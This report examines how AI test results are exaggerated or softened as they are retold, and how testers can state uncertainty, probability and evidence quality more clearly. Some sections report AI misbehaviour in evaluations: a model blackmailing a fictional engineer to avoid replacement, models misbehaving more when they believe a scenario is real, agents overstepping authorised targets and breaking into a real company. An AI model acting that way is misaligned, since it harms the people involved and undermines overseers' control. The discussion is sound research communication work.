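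Outside an experiment, people also hear the other side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed in 2010 that opposing arguments tended to cancel out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the arguments, most people gave more weight to the latest one because they had partly forgotten the earlier one. A Republican might have been more worried on 12 September, after reading Amodei's essay on slowing down AI, than on the 14th, after reading Trump's "hoax" posts. An experimenter who questioned him only on the 12th would have overestimated the essay's lasting effect.

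The counterarguments in AI Impacts' polls may have had such a strong effect because readers saw them last, with no reply. One commenter proposed adding a response to each counterargument. At Harvard, Soares could answer every objection that Kestin raised, and the audience's estimates rose despite the objections. A message that works in a debate may fail on a news site if its author can't answer objections there.

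Companies test messages too. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for the consultancy Teneo, that tested which arguments about AI change attitudes among 2,004 British adults. As more groups do this, audiences will hear more messages that each side has chosen because they are persuasive, whether or not they are informative.

Repetition might make up for some of the forgetting. A person who sees a similar headline every week has less time to forget the last one, and small effects could accumulate over months. But Pew's measure of general concern about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2026, despite many prominent warnings. The warnings may still have had an effect, because concern might have fallen without them.

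## How do technical findings change as they are retold?

Few people who hear about a test of an AI system read the testers' report. Most see a headline or a social media post, or hear a politician mention the result. By then a press officer, a journalist and several other people may each have shortened the account. They usually keep the most striking result and drop details that qualify it, such as the test conditions, the number of attempts, the comparison group and the margin of error. They often also drop the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do, as when "the model did this when we left it few other options" becomes "the model does this".

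### Press releases

Much of the exaggeration in news that scientists often blame on journalists is already in the press release. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories covering the research.

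| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A result from animals applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures don't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration, because press officers and reporters may independently overstate the same finding. But Bratton, Adams and colleagues found the same pattern in releases from 2014 and 2015 (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019).

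Press officers seem to gain little by exaggerating, since the exaggerated releases did not clearly attract more coverage. Caveats did not put journalists off either. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner et al., 2016) found that reporters were much more likely to include a caveat when the press release had one. Universities may have learned from this research. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams et al., 2020) found that press releases presented fewer correlations as causes after 2014, though the improvement could have another cause.

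It is unclear whether anyone has counted exaggerations in AI companies' announcements in the same way. The temptation to exaggerate may be greater there, because the same company often designs the test, writes the report and sells the product.

### Chains of people

In 2015 Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues published an experiment on how information about a risk changes as people pass it on. The first person in a chain of ten read about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent and told the second person, who told the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended up with different messages. People passed on their sense of how risky the substance was more accurately than the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already believed. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* notes that a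 group's first impression can grow stronger in this way even when the original information contradicted it.

In a 2018 experiment, Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills found that messages became more negative with each retelling, especially when the topic was one that people dread. Showing participants the original, balanced information again did not correct this. Warnings about AI and extinction are likely to become more negative too, although readers of a news article can look up the source, which participants in a laboratory cannot do.

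### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need for them. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR pays specialists to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the model, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

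In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours". The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. If those five counted equally, one faulty task could change the model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR called measurements in this range "unstable".

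Even METR's short version, "at least 16 hours", is easy to misread. It sounds like a guaranteed minimum, but the interval around the estimate starts at 8.5 hours. METR apparently chose the phrase because it had too few long tasks to measure a higher value.

Other accounts lost more of the finding. Vocolife's *Claude Mythos*, a short summary of another site's article, leaves out the interval and claims that the model can "reliably" handle very challenging work, although METR's figure describes tasks that the model fails half the time. Kate Lee pointed out in a newsletter from the media company Every that the model's time horizon at an 80% success rate is only a little over three hours.

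Drawing on a post by Alex Albert of Anthropic about an AI model's time horizon at 80% success, the news site gentic.news defined the measure as how long an agent can work before it needs human help. This is the first misunderstanding METR corrects in the Q&A on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Omitted detail | False belief it invites | METR's explanation or result |
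|---|---|---|
| The hours are human working time | The model works alone for 16 hours | AI agents usually finish several times faster than people |
| The model succeeds half the time | People can rely on it for 16-hour tasks | The time horizon at 80% success is much shorter |
| Most tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity | It can do any office work that takes 16 hours | Earlier models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a computer visually |
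| The tasks are self-contained and have clear goals | It can replace an experienced employee for two days | The human times are closer to those of a new hire, and agents do worse on messier tasks |
| The interval is wide | The model's exact lead over a rival is known | The true figure could plausibly be 8.5 or 55 hours |

Saying that an agent succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length can mislead people even when they repeat it correctly. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who expects a 50% chance of success on every task might keep retrying one that the agent will never complete.

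In January, METR (2026) published a list of the time-horizon measure's limitations by one of its main developers, who thought many people overstated its precision. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the developer had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The developer also saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. In March, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable choices of curve would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. So the three-hour figure for Mythos Preview is uncertain as well.

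METR's critics disagree about which result should be the headline. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts applied a finding about software to tasks in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result because those tasks are closest to real work. But leading with that figure would have left out how quickly the models were improving. The METR author considers the rate of improvement better established than any one model's time horizon.

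Politicians do not seem to quote the time horizon often, but it has reached them indirectly. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes that it contributed to the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI whose audience included the US vice president. According to METR's January note, changing one uncertain assumption in a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027* can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates programming from 2028 to 2050. Someone who remembers only the scenario's title will not know about that range.

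### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar computer games to test whether an AI model can work out rules and goals without instructions. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation behind the test, ARC Prize, published two scores for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. The other harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

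In its launch announcement, OpenAI claimed a score of 99.9% for Astra without naming the harness in the same sentence. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure then spread alongside a score of 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the older model's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not, the comparison made Astra's score look almost 13 times as high. With the standard harness for both models, it was 8 times as high. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the unfair comparison.

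The higher score is still a real result. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official harness understated its models' abilities. If the same settings tripled Sol's score from 7.8% to about 23%, Astra's 99.9% would still be roughly 4 times as high. According to TNW, any developer can use these features, so an article that reported only the 62.7% score would understate what customers can get from Astra.

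A headline has room for a model's scores both with and without a custom adapter. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives the score without the adapter as a figure and describes the other as "near-perfect". The software developer Simon Willison gave both figures in his blog post about the launch.

Some people also took the 99.9% as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It warned that its games, which have fixed rules and clear goals, do not represent the complexity of the real world.

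Even a careful reporter could have copied a wrong number from OpenAI's announcement that day. TNW cites a Fortune investigation that compared archived copies of the announcement. The hallucination rate listed for Astra, or how often it makes things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. An article written in between could have reported less than half the rate OpenAI now gives.

### The engineer who did not exist

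In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company. The model read invented emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and had a personal secret. The testers had deliberately left the model little choice except to use the secret or accept being replaced, and it often threatened to expose the engineer.

The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, does not mention that the threat was made in a test, though the summary below it does. A month later, an Agence France-Presse story in Fortune (2025) mentioned stress-testing in its headline but described the incident as if the engineer were real. It said that Claude had "lashed back", which suggests anger. Several paragraphs later, the story said that such behaviour appeared only in extreme tests, but not that the engineer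 was invented. In *Lawmakers, tech experts sound alarm over artificial intelligence's potential dangers*, Knutsson told Fox News readers that similar results were "happening right under our noses", then explained that the companies in the tests were fake.

Politicians repeated the story too. Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, reports that the Republican Neal Dunn raised it at a House hearing about competition with China. In January 2026 Lord Goldsmith told a British parliamentary committee that an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail "its managing engineer" in an experiment, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of the British parliament. He left out that the engineer was fictional and called the case a glimpse of losing control. Three weeks later, the Bishop of Hereford told the House of Lords that early examples of "super AI" had threatened "their programmers", as Hansard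 records. His version turned one commercial model into several superintelligent systems, and the fictional engineer into the systems' real creators.

The story was also reported again later. In February 2026, NDTV covered a video of an Anthropic policy chief discussing the research at a conference the year before. An X user had posted the video with the label "BREAKING". Someone who had already read about the test could easily have thought it had happened again.

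Retelling also changed what one percentage meant. After the first test, Anthropic studied 16 models from several companies. The Jerusalem Post later reported misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The 96% was the highest rate for any model over repeated attempts at one scenario, but the Post's wording makes it sound as if the models misbehaved in almost any situation. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that models generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when they had them.

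Some of the distortion may begin with researchers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language, which caused great excitement but failed. The paper criticises AI researchers for relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and using language that assumes AI systems have minds. It leaves open the possibility that AI systems scheme.

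People can also wrongly dismiss the result because it was "only a test". beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, reproducing Anthropic's summary, reports that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. A test can also have real victims, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during an evaluation. An accurate account therefore has to explain whether the AI was in a test and whether the people and systems it affected were real.

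### When "not found" becomes "safe"

Retelling can also make AI seem safer than the evidence allows. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI again reported how often models overstep their limits on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI told customers they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence".

The result is encouraging, but how much confidence it justifies depends on the number of attempts, which OpenAI did not give alongside the percentages. A model that oversteps 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 attempts without overstepping. If customers gave that model 10,000 similar tasks, it would overstep in about 300 of them. OpenAI also said that Sol ran without the commercial product's safeguards, but did not make clear in that comparison whether Astra did too. A reader who remembers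 only "0%" may conclude that Astra never exceeds its instructions.

In 2025 Anthropic said it had seen no evidence in real use of the behaviour from its study of invented scenarios. Readers could mistake this for proof that the behaviour had never occurred, as they could with OpenAI's review of the Medicare breach. The statement may also be out of date by the time somebody repeats it.

An admission of uncertainty can also turn into reassurance when it is retold. AISI wrote that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended networks. The Decoder explained METR's uncertainty carefully, but the same article reported that AISI assumed the attacks would at first affect only weak, unprotected networks. Readers might conclude that well-defended networks were safe for now, which AISI had not claimed.

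People can mistake testing for protection. In the January debate where Lord Goldsmith spoke, Lord Colgrain said that AISI "provides the safety check on new technology". But AISI could test models only under voluntary agreements with the companies, as Lord Tarassenko pointed out later that month. A company could decline a test or release a model despite a worrying result. Lord Colgrain's listeners could wrongly conclude that no model reaches the public until AISI has approved it.

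False reassurance can spread further than a true warning, at least at first. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes an experiment in which connected participants could tell one another that they were safe or in danger. In the first round with a simulated disaster, false "safe" signals spread further than true warnings. In later rounds the warnings spread further, presumably because participants had learned from earlier rounds. The public seldom gets such quick feedback about AI, because a model that passes a safety test may be in use for months before anyone discovers what the test missed.

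## How should a safety claim be stated to people who cannot check it?

A testing institute cannot control how journalists and politicians retell its results, but it can word them so they are harder to misunderstand. Researchers have compared ways of stating uncertainty, probability and the quality of evidence. Nearly all of these experiments were about medicine, climate or official statistics, so some of the lessons may not apply to AI.

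### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists and officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third was also told that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement.

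Across four of the experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and hardly affected trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The drop of 0.55 means that about 71% of readers who saw no uncertainty trusted the figure more than the average reader of the vague statement did. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% had no clear effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

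Readers' reaction to the vague statement may be sensible, since "somewhat higher or lower" gives them no idea how wrong the figure could be. The word "estimated", by contrast, conveyed too little uncertainty, since people who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was as certain as those who read "116,000" did.

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from this research that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers "is fine". That is reasonable advice for an AI test result, which is like an unemployment figure in that more measurement would make it more precise. The advice applies less clearly to a forecast of extinction, because van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about the past and present, and warn that people may treat uncertainty about the future differently. Their results therefore don't show whether Geoffrey Hinton loses trust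 by giving a range of 10% to 20%.

### What readers think "likely" means

AI developers often express probabilities in words, as Anthropic did when it called severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has also done this for years, and it gives each of its probability words a numerical definition.

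In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how people understand probability words. They had 223 people in and around an American university read sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the words, and others also saw a numerical range in each sentence.

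| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The numbers reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. Letting people look up the definitions in a separate table helped much less. People across 24 countries and 17 languages show the same tendency to read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends.

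If people read Anthropic's risk report as they read the sentences in the climate experiment, half of them would take "very unlikely" to mean a chance of one in three or more. The experiment may exaggerate the problem because some of its sentences were hard to follow, such as one saying it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But even readers who saw the numbers often got the probability wrong, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that people with weak number skills frequently misinterpret numerical probabilities.

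Official definitions don't solve the problem either, partly because they differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the IPCC and 60–90% to NATO. *Verbal probabilities* points out that how people read such words also depends on how severe or memorable the harm is. A reader might therefore take "unlikely" to mean a different probability for human extinction than for a billing error.

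The wording of a probability can also affect whether people think experts agree. In one British experiment in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 48% of participants thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists. Only 22% thought so when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it, although people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 20%. If the same is true for AI, calling a takeover "unlikely" will make some listeners suspect that experts disagree. Experts do disagree, but it is better to say so openly than to let the audience guess it from one word.

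A developer that has a numerical estimate should print it beside any verbal description of the risk, for example "very unlikely (under 5%)". If it has no estimate, it should say that it cannot put a number on the risk and explain why. An invented number would give a false impression of precision.

### Counts, percentages and relative risks

Saying how much a risk has grown without saying how large it was often misleads people. In 1995, British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill, and researchers later estimated that this led to about 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

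People can make the same mistake with AI results. When a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version, a headline could have reported that its hacking success had doubled. With so few attempts, chance could explain the whole difference. Readers can see this more easily from the counts, because "doubled" leaves out the number of attempts.

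Counts can mislead too. In 1997, Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated a cancer that killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that killed 24.14 of every 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. In an experiment published in 2000, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked mental health professionals whether to discharge a patient. Of those told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those told that such patients had a 20% chance of becoming violent. The count may have made the first group picture 20 violent people.

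None of these examples involved AI, but they suggest giving the actual count and using the same total for every model. "3 of its 10 attempts" is better than "30%", because 30% could also describe 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, which would be much stronger evidence. It is also better than "3 in 10", which some readers may take for a known, general rate.

### The quality of the evidence

A figure with a narrow range around it can still be unreliable if the study behind it was badly designed. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested whether people react to labels that describe the quality of evidence. In two experiments, 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about how well eye protection prevents the spread of COVID-19. In the first, trust in the information averaged 4.11 out of 7 when the evidence was labeled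 low quality and 4.74 when it was labeled high quality.

People who saw no quality label responded as if the evidence were high quality. An institute that doesn't mention a test's weaknesses may therefore lead readers to think the test is better than it is. Schneider and colleagues point out a dilemma, because in one experiment the "low" label also made people less willing to protect their eyes. But when an AI test is weak, readers should trust it less.

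Medical reviewers have an established system for grading evidence, but AI testers have nothing comparable that the public would recognise, so they need to state the specific weakness in their evidence. For example, "We made only ten attempts and nobody was defending the network" is more useful than "moderate quality".

### Warning readers about a likely mistake

A writer who knows how people tend to misunderstand a claim can prevent the misunderstanding. METR does this when it explains that its time horizons refer to human working hours. The mental-models method described earlier is one way to find which mistakes are common enough to address.

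We know little about how such warnings work on their own. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) used a text about COVID-19 vaccines that told readers the vaccines do not alter DNA. But the text also differed from the comparison text in other ways, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown.

Two recent studies tested warnings about AI's answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compares four sets of cards about the risks of asking a language model for health information, some of which explain what causes the risks. The outcomes include people's trust in language models and their confidence about when to rely on them. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated their trust in about ten paragraphs and how much a disclaimer had influenced them. According to its subtitle, AI disclaimers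 "create overconfidence". Neither study is about claims that a model is dangerous or safe, and ratings of trust and confidence don't measure what readers understood.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) argues that earlier research on communicating AI's risks and benefits was mainly for technical audiences, and proposes a card for both technical and non-technical readers. It is unclear whether anyone has tested how well ordinary readers understand a developer's safety report.

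### One test result, three versions

AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a writer can mislead people while saying almost nothing false. A campaigner who wanted to frighten people might write:

> An AI has taken over an entire company network by itself, a job that would take human experts 20 hours. According to the British government's testers, no AI had done this before, and future models will be more capable.

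Most importantly, readers don't learn that the network was simulated. They also don't learn that the model failed seven times, that AISI had given it access to the network, or that nobody was defending the network. Newspapers can also add emphasis. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word does not appear in AISI's post.

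Someone who wanted to calm people down might write:

> Anthropic's supposedly dangerous model failed a government hacking test in 7 of 10 attempts, even though the testers had let it into the network and nobody was defending it. It could not complete a second test at all. There is no proof that it can attack a well-defended company.

All of this was true in April, but it leaves out that no earlier model had succeeded. The failures are also less reassuring than they sound. If the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and all 32 in three attempts, its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 over all its attempts. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, five attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

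The second test simulated an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the parts that involved ordinary office computers, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions that some sceptics also point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview on a range of tests and whose release did not cause a catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview is harmless. Attackers may need time to learn how to use such models, and the comparison could also mean that both companies have built dangerous models.

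An accurate version needs more space:

> The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, could take over a simulated company network. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that the model can attack small, poorly protected networks once it is inside them. The institute does not know whether the model could attack a well-defended network, such as a large bank's. Anthropic gave the institute early access to the model, but the institute built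 and ran the test.

#### Why the accurate version says what it says

Readers need a comparison to tell whether 3 of 10 is impressive, so the text mentions earlier models straight away. It compares the two models' average steps because that measure is the same for both. It leaves out the model's 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which would need its own explanation and would not change the conclusion.

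The conclusion includes its own limits, so a journalist who copies the sentence about small, poorly protected networks will probably also copy "once it is inside them". The claim mentions a bank to prevent a likely misreading. The words "does not know" give readers no grounds to conclude either that the model can rob a bank or that banks are safe.

Readers can see from the last sentence who might have influenced the result. *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that AISI is a government body and had been testing earlier models on the same kinds of task since 2023. That makes AISI more independent than a developer testing its own product, although it needed Anthropic's cooperation. The text omits who paid for the computing time because AISI didn't state it in its post.

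A much shorter account can keep the most important conditions. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* mentions weak defences in its headline, and its short summary gives the number of successful attempts and says that the simulation lacked defenders. A writer with room for only one sentence could say, "An AI model took over a simulated, undefended company network in 3 of 10 attempts."

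### A briefing for a legislator

A legislator also needs to know which decision the result bears on. Imagine that a British committee is considering in December 2026 whether small public bodies should have to meet a basic security standard. Its members might receive this briefing:

> The committee is deciding whether councils, doctors' surgeries and other public bodies with small computer networks should have to meet a basic security standard, such as the government's Cyber Essentials scheme. According to the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), some AI models can now attack small, poorly protected networks once they are inside them. In April, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and a rival company's model in 3 of 10. Companies have released more capable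 models since. AISI built and ran the tests, and Anthropic gave it early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence comes from a few attempts on simulated networks without defenders, and AISI does not know how the models would perform against good defences. The tests also did not cover how an attacker would get into the network. The case for requiring a standard is that AISI recommends security updates, access controls and logging, and expects future models to be more capable. The case against is that small bodies would have to find money and staff, and the tests do not show how many attacks the standard would prevent. The committee should ask for an estimate of the cost.

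Policymakers told the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, which studied how to communicate evidence, that they wanted summaries like this to cover whether a policy works, what it costs, what harm it may do and how good the evidence is. A hacking test answers few of these questions. The briefing includes this limitation so that the committee doesn't mistake evidence of a threat for evidence that the standard works.

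The briefing gives AISI's conclusion before the figures because experiments suggest that policymakers may accept an expert conclusion and still misread the numbers behind it. It leaves out the 32 steps and the 20 hours because they would not affect the vote. It adds AISI's May results because a legislator who read only the April results would underestimate what the models can do.

The same test would be weaker evidence for a law requiring developers to let AISI test their models. It shows that such tests can find something important, but AISI got access to this model without such a law. A campaigner for compulsory testing would need other evidence, such as a case in which a company refused access.

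### Should the writer try to persuade?

The briefing does not tell the committee how to vote. In 2020, the writer Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues defended this restraint in five rules for communicating evidence. Kerr and colleagues summarise the rules as: inform people instead of persuading them, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct misinformation in advance.

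Kerr and colleagues also tested the rules on 1,034 British adults. Half read a text based on government documents that argued for a new nuclear power plant, and half read a balanced version rewritten to follow the rules. Readers rated the balanced version slightly more trustworthy (4.92 out of 7, compared with 4.70), and the difference was greatest among people who disliked nuclear power. But readers of the persuasive version were more likely to support the plant. In a similar experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, trust and willingness to be vaccinated were about the same for both texts.

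Balanced information can still persuade people. AIHA's *Frequencies and Fact Boxes* reports a German survey in which undecided people were more likely to get vaccinated after seeing a table of the benefits and harms. This probably depends on how strongly the facts support the claim. The facts favoured vaccination even with the harms included, but a balanced account of the risk of human extinction from AI would have to include the experts who find it implausible.

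#### The case for advocacy

Someone who believes that AI may soon kill everyone could find the five rules irresponsible. A person who smells smoke in a theatre warns the audience without first explaining how reliable her sense of smell is. AI companies also advertise their products, so if the people who warn about AI avoid persuasion, the public will hear one side argue and the other add caveats. Slowing down AI unnecessarily would also be the smaller mistake, because society would lose some years of benefits, whereas it cannot recover from extinction.

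In 1989, the climatologist Stephen Schneider said that scientists had to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but that getting public support seemed to require frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that this meant being both.

The argument about unequal mistakes is a good reason for caution, but not for exaggeration. If a 5% chance of extinction justifies slowing down AI, a campaigner can say "5%" and explain why that is too high. People who would support a slowdown only because they wrongly believed the chance was 50% would be agreeing to something they would reject if they knew the truth.

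#### When balance misleads

Giving both sides equal space is inaccurate when the evidence is much stronger on one side. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that 53% of a sample of articles in leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, although scientists overwhelmingly blamed humans. Stating how many experts hold each view may not fully correct the false impression. In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler showed people these numbers for economic questions. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side thought there was less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the numbers.

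Writers following the five rules should avoid false balance, but they still have to judge when balance is false. Nobody seriously disputes that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so a report of that result doesn't need to quote a critic who denies it. Experts do disagree about extinction, so an article that quoted only the worried side would misrepresent them. Koehler's result suggests that an article quoting one expert from each side could still mislead readers if it didn't make clear how many experts are on each side.

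#### When warnings or reassurances fail

False alarms can make people less willing to listen later. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that American tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Failed reassurance can do just as much harm. In 1990, Britain's agriculture minister tried to feed his young daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras to show that beef was safe. Six years later, the government announced that the cattle disease BSE had probably infected people, and a public inquiry later found that people felt betrayed.

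If everyone is alive in 2030, many people will conclude that Jacob Coxon's warning was wrong, even though a true risk of 10% would have left a 90% chance of survival. Stating the probability at the start makes that mistake somewhat less likely, but people who remember only the frightening part may still call the warning a false alarm.

Trust matters most to people and organisations that will need it again. AISI publishes test results every few months, and each report is less useful if readers suspect that AISI wrote the previous one to influence a vote. A campaign that needs to win one vote may accept losing trust to gain support, but this also reduces the trust that other people's warnings depend on. It is probably best for testers to inform and for campaigners to argue openly from the testers' findings without changing them. Kerr and colleagues suggest that one text could also do both,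 by giving balanced evidence and then an open recommendation, but they did not test this.

### Checking whether readers understood

Nobody has tried the three versions of the AISI result on readers, so people may misunderstand even the accurate one. The most direct check is to ask readers to explain the claim in their own words and compare their answers with what the testers found. Asking them whether the text was clear isn't enough, because people can find a text easy to read and still misunderstand it.

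European rules already require something like this for medicines. Drug makers have to test the leaflet in the packet on potential patients. The usual target is for 90% of people to find a given piece of information and 90% of those to show they understand it, or 81% overall.

A researcher could score people's accounts of the AISI result by giving two points for a complete answer and one for a partial answer.

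| Question | Complete answer | Errors to record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts | It hacked a real company; it always succeeds |
| What help did it have? | Orders to attack and access to the network | It decided to attack; it broke in from outside |
| How does it compare with earlier models? | It was the first to complete the attack | Earlier models were just as good; earlier models could do nothing |
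| What is still unknown? | Whether it could attack a well-defended network | Good defences will stop it; no defence will stop it |

Errors should be counted separately from the total score. A reader who scores 7 out of 8 may still believe that the model chose its target, and for a law on loss of control, that error could matter more than the points she gained. Two people should score each answer without knowing which version the reader saw. If they often disagree, the scoring rules need to be revised.

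The researcher would assign the versions at random and ask readers to explain the claim before asking specific questions, since they could infer from a question about defenders that defenders matter. With 200 readers per version, the margin of error on a difference between versions would be about 10 percentage points. She could question the same readers again a week later. If many had forgotten that the network was simulated, she would need to make that point more prominent.

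### The *International AI Safety Report 2026*

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is probably the most ambitious attempt so far to explain AI risks to governments. It mostly follows the five rules. It reviews evidence without recommending particular policies, and it gives each side's reasons in the disagreement about loss of control. Its discussion of the "evaluation gap" warns that a test result may not predict what a model will do in real use.

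It also prevents some misunderstandings by defining its terms. Its strict definition of "loss of control", for example, should keep a careful reader from applying the term to the Medicare breach. Other passages are easier to misread. A legislator who reads that AI could perform or assist with some of the tasks in 60% of jobs may remember that 60% of jobs will disappear. The figure needs a note beside it saying plainly that it is not a forecast of job losses.

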